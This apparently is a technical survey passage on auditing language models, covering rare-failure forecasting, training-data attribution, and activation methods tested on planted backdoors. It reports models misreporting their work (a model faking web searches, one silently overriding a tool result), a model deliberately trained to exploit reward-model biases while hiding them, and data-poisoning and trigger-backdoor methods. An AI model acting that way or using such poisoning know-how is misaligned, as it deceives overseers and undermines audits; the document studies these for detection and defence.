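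For example, suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 for the top query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the top query in 100,000, which gives probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. In practice, the researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

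One set of tests gave Claude models generated requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. Other tests used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

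None of the tests covered a change in the kind of query between evaluation and deployment. Extrapolation also requires the trend to continue beyond the sample. If a model misbehaves only after a secret trigger phrase, and no sampled query contains the phrase, the highest probabilities in the sample do not indicate the failure. Extrapolating probe scores from a sample of activations has the same problem.

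Measuring small elicitation probabilities takes many answers per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number needed by a factor of 10 to 20. They drew answers from an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often, then reweighted them to match the original. Their experiments with plain sampling show that single answers are misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B answered 313 harmful requests once each, choosing the most likely token at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

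Rewording a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is of little use for another. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst case over a set of reworded requests, but they extrapolated much less far than Jones and colleagues, using 30% of the set to predict the other 70%. Their tests used small open models, single-turn requests and a fallible automated judge. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman and Gillman, 2026) presents a general framework for analysing rare properties of model outputs. According to Angell and colleagues, its experiments measured the readability of text from a model trained on very simple stories.

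The closest test to real use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast, which they compared with real traffic after release. Across 60 comparisons from three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. OpenAI has begun to use the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

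The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The error appears to have occurred mainly because the simulation didn't reproduce the production environment closely enough, which a larger sample wouldn't have fixed.

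These forecasts extrapolate from one model to the next, but not to rarer events. Williams and colleagues warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the arithmetic above, the simulation would miss it about 90% of the time. They suggest drawing more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling, as importance sampling does.

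## How compression changes data attribution results

When an audit finds a harmful behaviour, the developer will want to know which training examples caused it. Data attribution methods score every training example for its effect on a chosen output, and with large models they have to compress what they record about each example. Researchers can check the scores by removing the top-ranked examples and retraining the model. This tests compression more directly than an error bound does, because it shows whether those examples caused the behaviour.

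### Influence functions

The ideal score for a training example is the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) on some query if the developer left the example out and retrained. Measuring this takes one training run per example. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the estimate in three steps:

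1. Slightly reduce the weight of one training example. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples should cancel out. The change upsets this balance in proportion to the example's gradient, g.
2. The parameters shift until the gradients balance again. The shift is proportional to H⁻¹g, where H is the curvature of the training loss.
3. The dot product of this shift with the query's gradient, q, gives the change in the query's loss.

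The score is therefore q · H⁻¹g, and a positive score means removing the example would raise the query's loss. The derivation assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

H has one row and one column per parameter, so many methods replace it with GᵀG + λI, where each row of G is one training example's gradient. GᵀG is a second-moment matrix computed from gradients instead of activations, and the damping term λI keeps the inverse stable.

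Suppose a model has two parameters and four training examples with gradients (5, 5), (4, 4), (3, 3) and (1, −1), the same numbers as in the four-token table. Without damping, each example's influence on itself equals its leverage score: 0.5, 0.32, 0.18 and 1. The fourth example scores highest, although a rank-1 approximation would drop it completely. Dividing by the curvature magnifies weak directions, which compression tends to lose.

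### How activations enter the gradient

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an activation a by a table of weights. During training, a backward signal b records how the loss changes with each coordinate of the layer's output. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the jth coordinate of a and adds the result to the ith output, so the gradient for that weight on one token is bᵢ × aⱼ. If a is (1, −1) and b is (2, 3), the layer's gradient is a table with rows (2, −2) and (3, −3). This table is the outer product of b and a, and the gradient for a whole text is the sum of these tables over its tokens.

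An exhaustive pass over the activations therefore collects one of the two ingredients of every gradient. Collecting the other requires a backward pass, which roughly triples the compute. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *dattri-LLM* that storing both ingredients for each token takes less space than storing the full gradient if the text is short enough. For the largest layers of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the limit is about 3,000 tokens.

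Given the same structure, the similarity of two texts' gradients, measured by their dot product, is a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each text. Each pair contributes the similarity of its activations multiplied by the similarity of its backward signals. Two tokens with nearly identical activations therefore contribute nothing if their backward signals are perpendicular, and they lower the total if the signals point in opposite directions.

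### LoGRA and LoRIF

LoGRA, a method from 2024, uses random projection to shrink a layer's input activations and the gradients with respect to its outputs before multiplying them to get the weight gradient. In one setting for OLMo-3-7B, this reduces a large layer's gradient for each example from an 11,008 by 4,096 matrix to an 86 by 32 matrix, or 2,752 numbers.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses this small table again by approximating it as the outer product of two vectors, which takes only 86 + 32 = 118 numbers to store. This also makes room for a milder projection. A table of 688 by 256 has 64 times as many entries as LoGRA's, but LoRIF stores it as 944 numbers, about a third as many as LoGRA stores for its smaller table.

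The curvature matrix for a table of that size would take up about 124 GB per layer. LoRIF avoids building it by running randomized SVD with three power iterations on the stored gradients and keeping the top 256 directions, which take up about 0.2 GB. In all other directions, it uses only the damping term.

GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, was small enough for Li and colleagues to check the scores by retraining. They trained the model on 100 random halves of its data, five times each. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between the results predicted from the scores and the actual results across these halves, averaged over the queries. For larger models, they used the tail-patch score. They took the 8 or 48 top-ranked examples for a query, trained the model on them for one more step, and measured how much the probability of the query's target text rose.

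| Model | Method | Stored gradients (GiB) | Time per batch of queries (seconds) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 575 | 211 | LDS 0.31 |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF | 511 | 287 | LDS 0.34 |
| GPT-2 small | LoGRA | 144 | 56 | LDS 0.21 |
| GPT-2 small | LoRIF | 17 | 26 | LDS 0.21 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1,639 | 782 | Tail-patch 0.55% |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 81 | 36 | Tail-patch 0.50% |
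| OLMo-3-7B | LoRIF | 647 | 470 | Tail-patch 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1,815 | 1,088 | Tail-patch 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 334 | 223 | Tail-patch 0.26% |
| Apertus-70B | LoRIF | 1,335 | 844 | Tail-patch 0.39% |

On OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF can use 20 times less storage than LoGRA and keep about 90% of LoGRA's tail-patch score. This is surprising, because the single outer product holds only 31–39% of the energy in the projected gradients. The second compression did more harm on GPT-2 small with the mildest projection, where it lowered the LDS from 0.35 to 0.21 while cutting storage from 2,298 to 17 GiB. For a fixed amount of storage, a larger table with a crude approximation usually did better than a small table with an accurate one.

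Li and colleagues also tested how well the scores predict the effect of leaving one text out of training. They trained GPT-2 small on the full set of 1,024 texts and on 50 versions of it, each missing a different text. They repeated each training run from 50 random starts, for 2,550 runs in total, and averaged the results. The rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGRA. The scores therefore carry information about individual texts, but an auditor shouldn't rely on their exact order.

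For many different sensitive queries, LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked the same fine-tuning example first. In it, the model voices safety concerns about a request for a discriminatory speech, then writes the speech anyway. A search for similar activations did not find this example. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to add a disclaimer and then comply. They propose replacing such examples with refusals and testing the model again, which would check this explanation.

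### From fine-tuning data to a pretraining set

The largest of these runs covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, each cut off at 512 tokens. That is at most 1.9 billion tokens, and Kimi K2's training set is about 8,000 times larger. The runs also weren't exhaustive, because they skipped everything after the first 512 tokens of an example (1,024 for OLMo-3-7B).

For a full pretraining dataset, computing the gradients would be a bigger obstacle than storing them in compressed form. At the 0.4 megabytes per example of the larger Apertus run, compressed gradients for every 4,096-token sequence in Kimi K2's training set would take up about 1,400 terabytes, compared with 16 billion terabytes for full gradients. But the Apertus run took about 200 hours on two GPUs, and at that speed Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would take at least 3 million GPU-hours, more than DeepSeek-V3's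 entire pretraining. Li and colleagues leave tests on pretraining data to future work.

An attribution method that can handle a large model may not be able to handle a large dataset. Liu and colleagues ran attribution on models of up to 110 billion parameters, but their speed tests scored only 512 training sequences per run.

### When projection preserves influence scores

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that random projection can distort influence scores even when it roughly preserves the lengths of gradients, because the scores depend on the inverse of the curvature matrix and projection changes the matrix to be inverted. Researchers usually justify projecting gradients on the grounds that it roughly preserves their lengths.

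Without damping, all scores for gradients in the space spanned by the training gradients are exact if no two different gradients in that space have the same projection. If two do, no bound on the relative error can hold for every gradient in the space.

We can see both cases in the two-parameter model. Any projection onto two independent directions gives the exact scores. If we keep only the first coordinate of each gradient, the four self-influence scores become 0.49, 0.31, 0.18 and 0.02. The first three barely change, but the fourth was 1 before the projection. The first and fourth examples also get an influence score of 0.10 on each other, when the exact score is zero.

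Exact scores therefore require at least as many projected coordinates as the gradients have independent directions. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the gradients usually have about one independent direction per example, so 3.8 million examples would require millions of coordinates.

Damping lowers this requirement because the necessary size then depends on the effective dimension, which counts a direction with energy E as E/(E + λ) of a direction. With λ = 10, the two directions in the example count as 100/110 and 2/12, or about 1.1 in total. For an error level ε, the number of coordinates a projection needs is proportional to the effective dimension divided by ε². Hu and colleagues prove that Gaussian projections can't improve on this scaling in the worst case.

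This guarantee is weak for rare examples. When the query is itself a training example, the guarantee allows an error of up to ε if both examples have an undamped self-influence of 1. With λ = 100, the fourth example's damped self-influence is 2/102, or about 0.02, so even ε = 0.05 allows an error larger than that score.

Two other results matter for audits:

- Methods like LoGRA project activations and backward signals separately. This is cheaper, but the total number of coordinates in the guarantee grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².
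- A query from outside the training data can have a gradient component that no training example shares. This component has no effect on the exact score, but projection lets some of it leak in. The bound on this leakage again requires a size proportional to the full number of independent directions, even with damping.

An auditor's queries will often be new, so the leakage bound will often apply. In tests on three small image classifiers with 5,000 training examples each, leakage fell quickly as the projection dimension grew. A projection dimension 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough to bring the LDS close to its best attainable value.

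Heavy damping makes projection more accurate but can make the scores less useful. As λ grows, the ranking approaches one based on plain dot products of gradients, which don't correct for curvature. In Li and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, plain dot products had an LDS of 0.06, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA with the same storage. Hu and colleagues found that an intermediate λ was usually best for predicting the results of retraining. They recommend first choosing λ on a validation set with a large projection, then deciding how small the projection can be. They also cite evidence that the weak directions damping suppresses may matter for matching true leave-one-out effects.

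### Small errors with poor predictions

The attribution method MAGIC avoids the assumptions behind influence functions by working backward through every step of the actual training run. This gives the exact rate at which a query's loss changes with the weight of each training example. The method requires one backward pass through the run per query, and each pass takes about as much compute as training.

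Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the number of replays by running each one on a weighted mixture of queries. Full attribution would produce a table with one row per query and one column per training example. Each replay gives one weighted mixture of the table's rows, and the method then approximates every row from these mixtures.

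They developed two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE tries to capture as much of the table's energy as possible. SPELL first rescales the queries so that each counts about equally. The researchers compared both with random mixtures, using an image classifier with 10 million parameters and a language model with 92 million, which they fine-tuned on 2,048 short passages from children's stories. To measure the LDS, they retrained each model 300 times, removing a random 1% of the data each time. These are the results for 500 queries:

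| Method | Replays | Energy captured, image model | LDS, image model | Energy captured, language model | LDS, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 100 | 97% | 0.34 | 72% | 0.43 |
| Random mixtures | 100 | 90% | 0.36 | 56% | 0.45 |
| SPELL | 100 | 38% | 0.45 | 47% | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 100% | 0.91 | 100% | 0.995 |

For the image model, MAGE captured 97% of the energy but predicted retraining worse than random mixtures did. Even the best possible rank-100 approximation, computed from the full table, had an LDS of only 0.34. A few queries have much longer rows than the rest and account for most of the energy, while the LDS weights all queries equally. An approximation can therefore capture most of the energy and still lose the short rows, such as the fourth token's row in the four-token table.

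This is good experimental evidence that compression can have a small total error and still give wrong answers to most queries. It also suggests that an auditor should decide how much each query matters before compressing anything. SPELL did better because its method includes this step, although it still lost about half of MAGIC's accuracy.

An auditor who cares about one behaviour may not need to compress. A single replay can process any fixed mixture of queries, so it can give the exact influence of every training example on the average loss over all 500. The auditor would still need to be able to repeat the original training run exactly.

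### Whether the top-ranked examples are relevant

A score can predict the results of retraining well on average and still not lead an auditor to the right texts. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training one model on the full training data and another on the same data without any sentence that had a certain property. They kept the test questions that only the model trained on the full data got right, then counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences for each question had the property.

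The models were GPT-2 designs trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and the researchers scored a sample of 5 million sentences with three methods, all using projected gradients. They ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct answer than an incorrect one. On the largest model, the best method's top ten contained the property this often:

| Property | Share of top ten |
|---|---|
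| "There are few cars" (rather than "There are all cars") | 86% |
| Word order in questions, and words such as "anymore" that need a negation | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" (rather than "herself") | 30% |
| Facts, such as the capital of Poland | 35% |

Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself". For facts, most of the top-ranked sentences for a model trained on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two entities. A keyword search found the "himself" sentences perfectly, but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

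Some of the failures have other causes than compression. Removing the sentences that supported a fact lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, so the models must have learned many facts from less direct evidence. When a model learns a fact this way, no short list of examples fully explains its behaviour.

Sindlinger and colleagues also compared different ways of compressing the same curvature method, using 16 pairs of queries per grammatical property. Two versions that used random projection ranked the relevant sentences very similarly, with correlations of 0.90–0.97. A version that used low-rank approximations of the query gradients had correlations of only 0.20–0.75 with those two. Yet its share of relevant sentences in the top ten was at most six percentage points below the best version's. The choice of compression can therefore greatly change the order of individual examples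 while having little effect on how many of the top ten are relevant.

### Attribution from activations alone

The approach that needs the least compute skips gradients and looks for training examples whose activations are similar to the query's. Li and colleagues tested a simple version that compares the last layer's activation for the last token of each text. In their test on OLMo-3-7B, a separate language model rated its top results as more relevant to the query than LoGRA's, but its tail-patch score was only 0.14%, about a quarter of LoGRA's. It found texts that resembled the query but had little effect on the model's answer.

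Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports much better results with a different design. The researchers studied OLMo 2 7B, which learned to comply with some harmful requests during preference training, but only if the request came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. Each training example consisted of a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. The method works as follows:

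1. For 150 prompts that trigger the behaviour, average the activations over the harmful response and subtract the average for the earlier model's refusal. The mean of these differences is the probe.
2. For each training example, subtract the average activation of the rejected response from that of the accepted one.
3. Rank the examples by how closely their difference points in the probe's direction.

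In most of the highest-ranked examples, the accepted response complied with an objectionable request and the rejected one refused. The researchers then edited the dataset of 378,000 examples, retrained the model and measured harmful responses to 120 other prompts. Removing the top 30,000 examples reduced these responses by 63%, and swapping their accepted and rejected labels reduced them by 78%, with a small loss in mathematical ability. Twenty language models had generated the responses in the dataset, and removing the data from the four worst reduced harmful responses by 84%.

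Once the probe was built, ranking the dataset with it took about 12 GPU-hours ($30). A gradient-based method took 128 GPU-hours ($320), and ranking by a language model cost $500. Both did worse than the probe when the researchers removed 30,000 examples, but better when they removed the smallest number tested.

The preference data probably explains much of the difference from the simpler activation search. Subtracting the rejected response from the accepted one shows which way training pushed the model, information that a gradient carries through the backward signal. Ordinary pretraining text has no rejected version to subtract. The probe also averages over 150 prompts, whereas the simpler search handled one query at a time.

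Removing 8% of a dataset tests a large group of examples together, so it doesn't show which of the 30,000 were responsible. The test also suits a behaviour that many examples contribute to. If only a handful had caused the behaviour, a method would have needed to rank them near the very top, where the probe had no advantage over the other methods.

Goodfire also looked for behaviours without choosing one in advance. It compared random training examples with the model's changed responses to random user prompts and grouped those with similar differences. One group consisted of harmful requests that the model had begun to accept. Some of these requests included formatting instructions and others did not, and Goodfire does not claim that the technique alone would have identified the specific trigger.

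## Tests of activation methods on models with known answers

Retraining a model to check a method is expensive, and it helps only once someone has found a behaviour to explain. Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a model, or build a control with nothing to find, and see whether a method gives the right answer. These experiments help test whether the directions a method returns are ones an auditor would want, which error bounds don't establish.

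### Spectral signatures

The earliest of these tests involve backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, for example by adding a small brown mark to pictures of cars and labelling them as cats. A network trained on this data classifies unmarked images correctly but labels any car with the mark as a cat.

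Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used the SVD to find the poisoned images:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record every image's activation at a late layer and subtract the class average.
3. Find the top right singular vector of this table and square each image's score along it.
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number that could be poisoned, and train again.

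The method relies on the poisoned images shifting the activations in a consistent direction. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class, and let σ² be the largest variance that the activations of either the clean or the poisoned images have in any direction. If the averages of the two groups are a distance D apart, mixing the groups adds ε(1 − ε)D² of variance along the line between their averages. Tran and colleagues prove that the top singular vector separates the groups almost completely if D² is at least 6σ²/ε. With 5% poisoning, D must be at least about 11σ to meet this condition.

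They tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. In one example, where the poisoned images were cars labelled as cats, the poison raised the largest singular value from 1,017 to 1,884 and the second largest from 892 to only 1,031. The method removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 main runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but in all 16 runs the trigger caused the retrained network to misclassify images at most one percentage point more often than a network trained on clean data. The same analysis failed on raw pixels, so the method needed the network's activations.

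Later work found cases where the top singular vector misses the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs an example in which clean activations vary widely in most directions but hardly at all along the one that the poison uses. The poisoned examples are far from the clean ones relative to the clean variation in that direction, but the top principal component can be almost perpendicular to it. Ordinary whitening doesn't help, because it leaves PCA no leading direction to find. The solution is to whiten with an estimate of the clean data's variation that a minority of outliers can't distort. Hayase, Kong and colleagues took this approach in *SPECTRE* (2021) and reported that it completely removed the backdoor wherever the benchmark attacks had worked.

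Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on two language models that write summaries of computer code. The poisoned examples contained harmless extra code or renamed variables, and all had the same false summary. Without a defence, every attack succeeded every time. This is how often attacks still succeeded, on average, after the defence had removed 10% or 15% of the data:

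| Poisoned share of the data | Scoring with 1–3 singular vectors | Scoring with 10–50 singular vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 10.8% |
| 5% | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| 10% | 90.1% | 91.7% |

With 1% of the data poisoned, the poison probably added too little variance to reach the top three directions but enough to reach the top ten or more. With 10% poisoned, the defence had to identify the poisoned examples almost perfectly, because it removed little more data than the attacker had poisoned. No setting worked against every attack. The share of poisoned examples removed was a weak predictor of whether the attack still worked, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the cleanliness of the remaining data.

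Poisoning rates for large language models can be far lower. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make any of them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. At that rate, the 2018 theorem guarantees detection only if the groups are at least about 1,900σ apart. Detection might still be possible at a smaller distance, but the success at 5% is little evidence of whether it is.

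Attackers can also design poisoned data whose activations look ordinary to a detector. Spectral signatures found none of the poisoned images in most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019). Researchers still use spectral signatures as part of larger defences, such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026).

### Sparse autoencoders and rare concepts

A sparse autoencoder is also a factorization, since it approximates the activation matrix by a table of latent activities multiplied by a table of directions. But no theorem limits what it misses. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet to minimise the average over tokens of

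squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the latents' activities).

Here each latent's direction has length one, and λ controls how strongly training favours sparsity.

This objective gives little weight to rare features. Suppose a feature adds a component of length s along a direction that no other latent covers. Without a latent for the feature, the loss is s² higher on every token where it occurs. The best activity for a latent with that direction is s − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (s − λ/2)² on each such token. With s = 10 and λ = 5, the reduction is about 56 per token. If the feature occurs on one token in a million, the average reduction over all tokens is only 0.00006, so a latent for something more common will usually lower the loss more.

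Templeton and colleagues measured this effect with 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents and checked which concepts had a latent of their own. They counted a latent as "dead" if it was never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the latents were dead, which left about 12 million live ones. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the training data was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

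By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. At the width of Kimi K2, that dictionary would have about 14 trillion parameters for a single layer, 14 times as many as the model. Even a behaviour that appears in one transcript in a million could be similarly hard to capture. If each transcript has 10,000 tokens and the behaviour is active on 100 tokens in the transcript where it appears, it occurs on one token in 100 million. A latent that did capture it would probably count as dead, because a sample of 10 million tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no example.

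These dictionaries lack latents for some of what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Several broader latents can together pick out a borough that has no latent of its own, so the reconstruction may still contain that information, but an auditor reading the list of latents would not find it.

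### A control with nothing learned

Dictionary latents often look meaningful. Researchers usually measure this with automated interpretability scores, which reflect how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent is active.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the open Pythia models and on copies with random weights. The random copies had learned nothing about language, yet their latents often scored about as well on automated interpretability metrics as those from the trained models. The score curves overlapped in Pythia-6.9B, the largest model, and were further apart in the smallest. As a further control, they gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, and scores fell almost to chance.

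A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent activation, so an SAE can learn a latent for a particular word, which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models, latents remained tied to one or a few tokens at every depth.

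The control shows that a high score isn't evidence that a latent reflects anything the model learned, though SAEs may still find nontrivial features in trained models. The 2023 comparison that helped SAEs replace PCA used this kind of score. Its ranking of the two methods on the same trained models is still valid, but may partly reflect how well each method isolates individual words.

### Searching for unusual score distributions

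Independent component analysis (ICA) finds directions using much less compute. It first whitens the activations, so every direction has the same energy, and then looks for directions whose scores are as far as possible from a normal distribution. Suppose one direction has normally distributed scores with a variance of 1, and another has scores of 10 or −10 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Both have the same energy, so PCA can't distinguish them. ICA picks the second, which is more likely to represent a specific concept.

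*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied independent component analysis (ICA) to three small language models, using one million activations per layer, whereas Gemma Scope stored about 20 pebibytes of activations in total. Standard ICA converged for only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. Liu and Han then rescaled every activation to the same length, which limits the effect of massive activations. They also accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged, and used fewer components for difficult layers. With rescaling and the looser acceptance rule, ICA succeeded on ten of the 12 layers.

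They then tested the components on SAEBench, a set of tests with labelled concepts. The components were competitive with public SAEs at identifying concepts from a few directions and consistently did better than principal components. The components also did better than the SAEs in tests that removed a small or medium number of directions to disrupt one concept while leaving others intact. Some components had no close match among the SAE latents, so an auditor might benefit from using both methods.

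ICA is less promising for very rare directions. It can return no more components than the activation has coordinates, and a feature that occurs on one token in a million has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million tokens. Enlarging the sample adds a lot of computation because every iteration reads all the activations again. On GPT-2 Small, ICA took more than 200 iterations per layer on average, so an auditor who couldn't store the activations would have to run the model hundreds of times.

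### Describing activations in words

The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe activations in text instead of using a fixed list of directions. One copy of the target model, the verbalizer, describes a single activation in up to about 500 tokens, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

Both copies first learn from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. After this stage, the descriptions preserve 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, which raises the figure to 60–80%.

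This reward doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, so the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, points out that the descriptions get their "internal monologue" style partly from the initial summaries, so auditors shouldn't treat that style as evidence that the model thinks in such sentences.

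The main test with a known answer used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately misaligned. They trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases while hiding this. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to the study, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the test as a game that an auditor wins by uncovering the single motivation behind all the odd behaviours. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

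Agents with an NLA could win without seeing any of the model's training data. They typically provoked one of the odd behaviours and then found descriptions that linked it to known reward-model biases. An SAE trained on the same general text as the NLA gave no reliable help. It had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. In earlier work, SAEs had helped agents win only when the SAEs were trained on data that included the invented documents. The NLA wasn't trained on these documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the misaligned model, so they already contained some of what it had learned.

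The win rate was still only 12–15%, according to Dubach, though this was four to five times the baseline. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report several results that limit the advantage:

- NLAs did not significantly increase the number of individual odd behaviours that agents found.
- An NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model never mentioned reward models, while one trained just before the midpoint did.
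- Agents that could search the pretraining data alone found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit.

The researchers also widened the grading rule from earlier work to accept evidence from the model's internals. That seems fair, but it makes the results harder to compare with older ones.

### Confabulation and cost

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements about the general theme were more often true than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true statement usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements.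 The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

An auditor can check these statements against the text, but has no similar way to check statements about what the model was thinking. The error rate for that second kind is unknown, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and test them with other methods. In one case, they rigged a code execution tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose correct answer was 491, and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. A separate analysis of which latents had influenced the output supported this.

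NLAs also take too much compute for an exhaustive audit. They generate about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the 30 billion tokens in 3 million transcripts would require generating about 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Kimi K2's training set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token even in a single transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. Auditors therefore need a method that takes less compute, such as a probe, to select which tokens to describe.

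### Dependence on the dataset

All these methods work from activations, so their results depend on the text that produced the activations. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) demonstrates this with a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan ran PCA on clean and triggered prompts together, and the triggered prompts formed a separate group when there were 313 of them but not when there were only ten.

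Zhong and Raghunathan also cite results from AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts. When the share of positive examples fell from 50% to 1%, the F1 score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 for SAEs and from 0.695 to 0.038 for PCA. Part of this drop occurs because F1 depends on the share of positives, even when a detector's error rates stay the same. For example, a detector that catches 70% of positives and wrongly flags 5% of negatives has an F1 score of 0.80 on balanced data and 0.21 when 1% of examples are positive. In the second case, an auditor would still face about seven false alarms for every correct detection.

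Their alternative, WeightWatch, takes its directions from the model's weights. It subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and computes the SVD of the difference. The top singular vectors show where fine-tuning changed the model's outputs most. WeightWatch takes 20 directions from each of two weight matrices in every layer, records the lowest and highest similarity between ordinary activations and each direction, and flags any text whose activations fall outside that range.

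If n texts come from the same distribution, the latest one has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that it causes a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For a model with 32 layers and 1,280 directions, that is about 0.26% for the millionth text.

WeightWatch flagged 56–100% of responses to triggered prompts across nine combinations of trigger and training method, with false alarms on about 1% or less of ordinary text. On five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning, it detected 99–100% of triggered prompts, while a simpler method that measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations detected 12–97%.

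WeightWatch needs the weights of the original model. It can find suspicious directions without any triggered text, but an auditor who searches a dataset with them will see the backdoor operate only if the dataset contains the trigger. WeightWatch can also miss triggered prompts if the data used to set the normal range contains the trigger. One backdoor used the words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in that data, and WeightWatch flagged only 27% of the triggered prompts. Detection was much better when Zhong and Raghunathan repeated the experiment with different words.

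### From planted behaviours to natural ones

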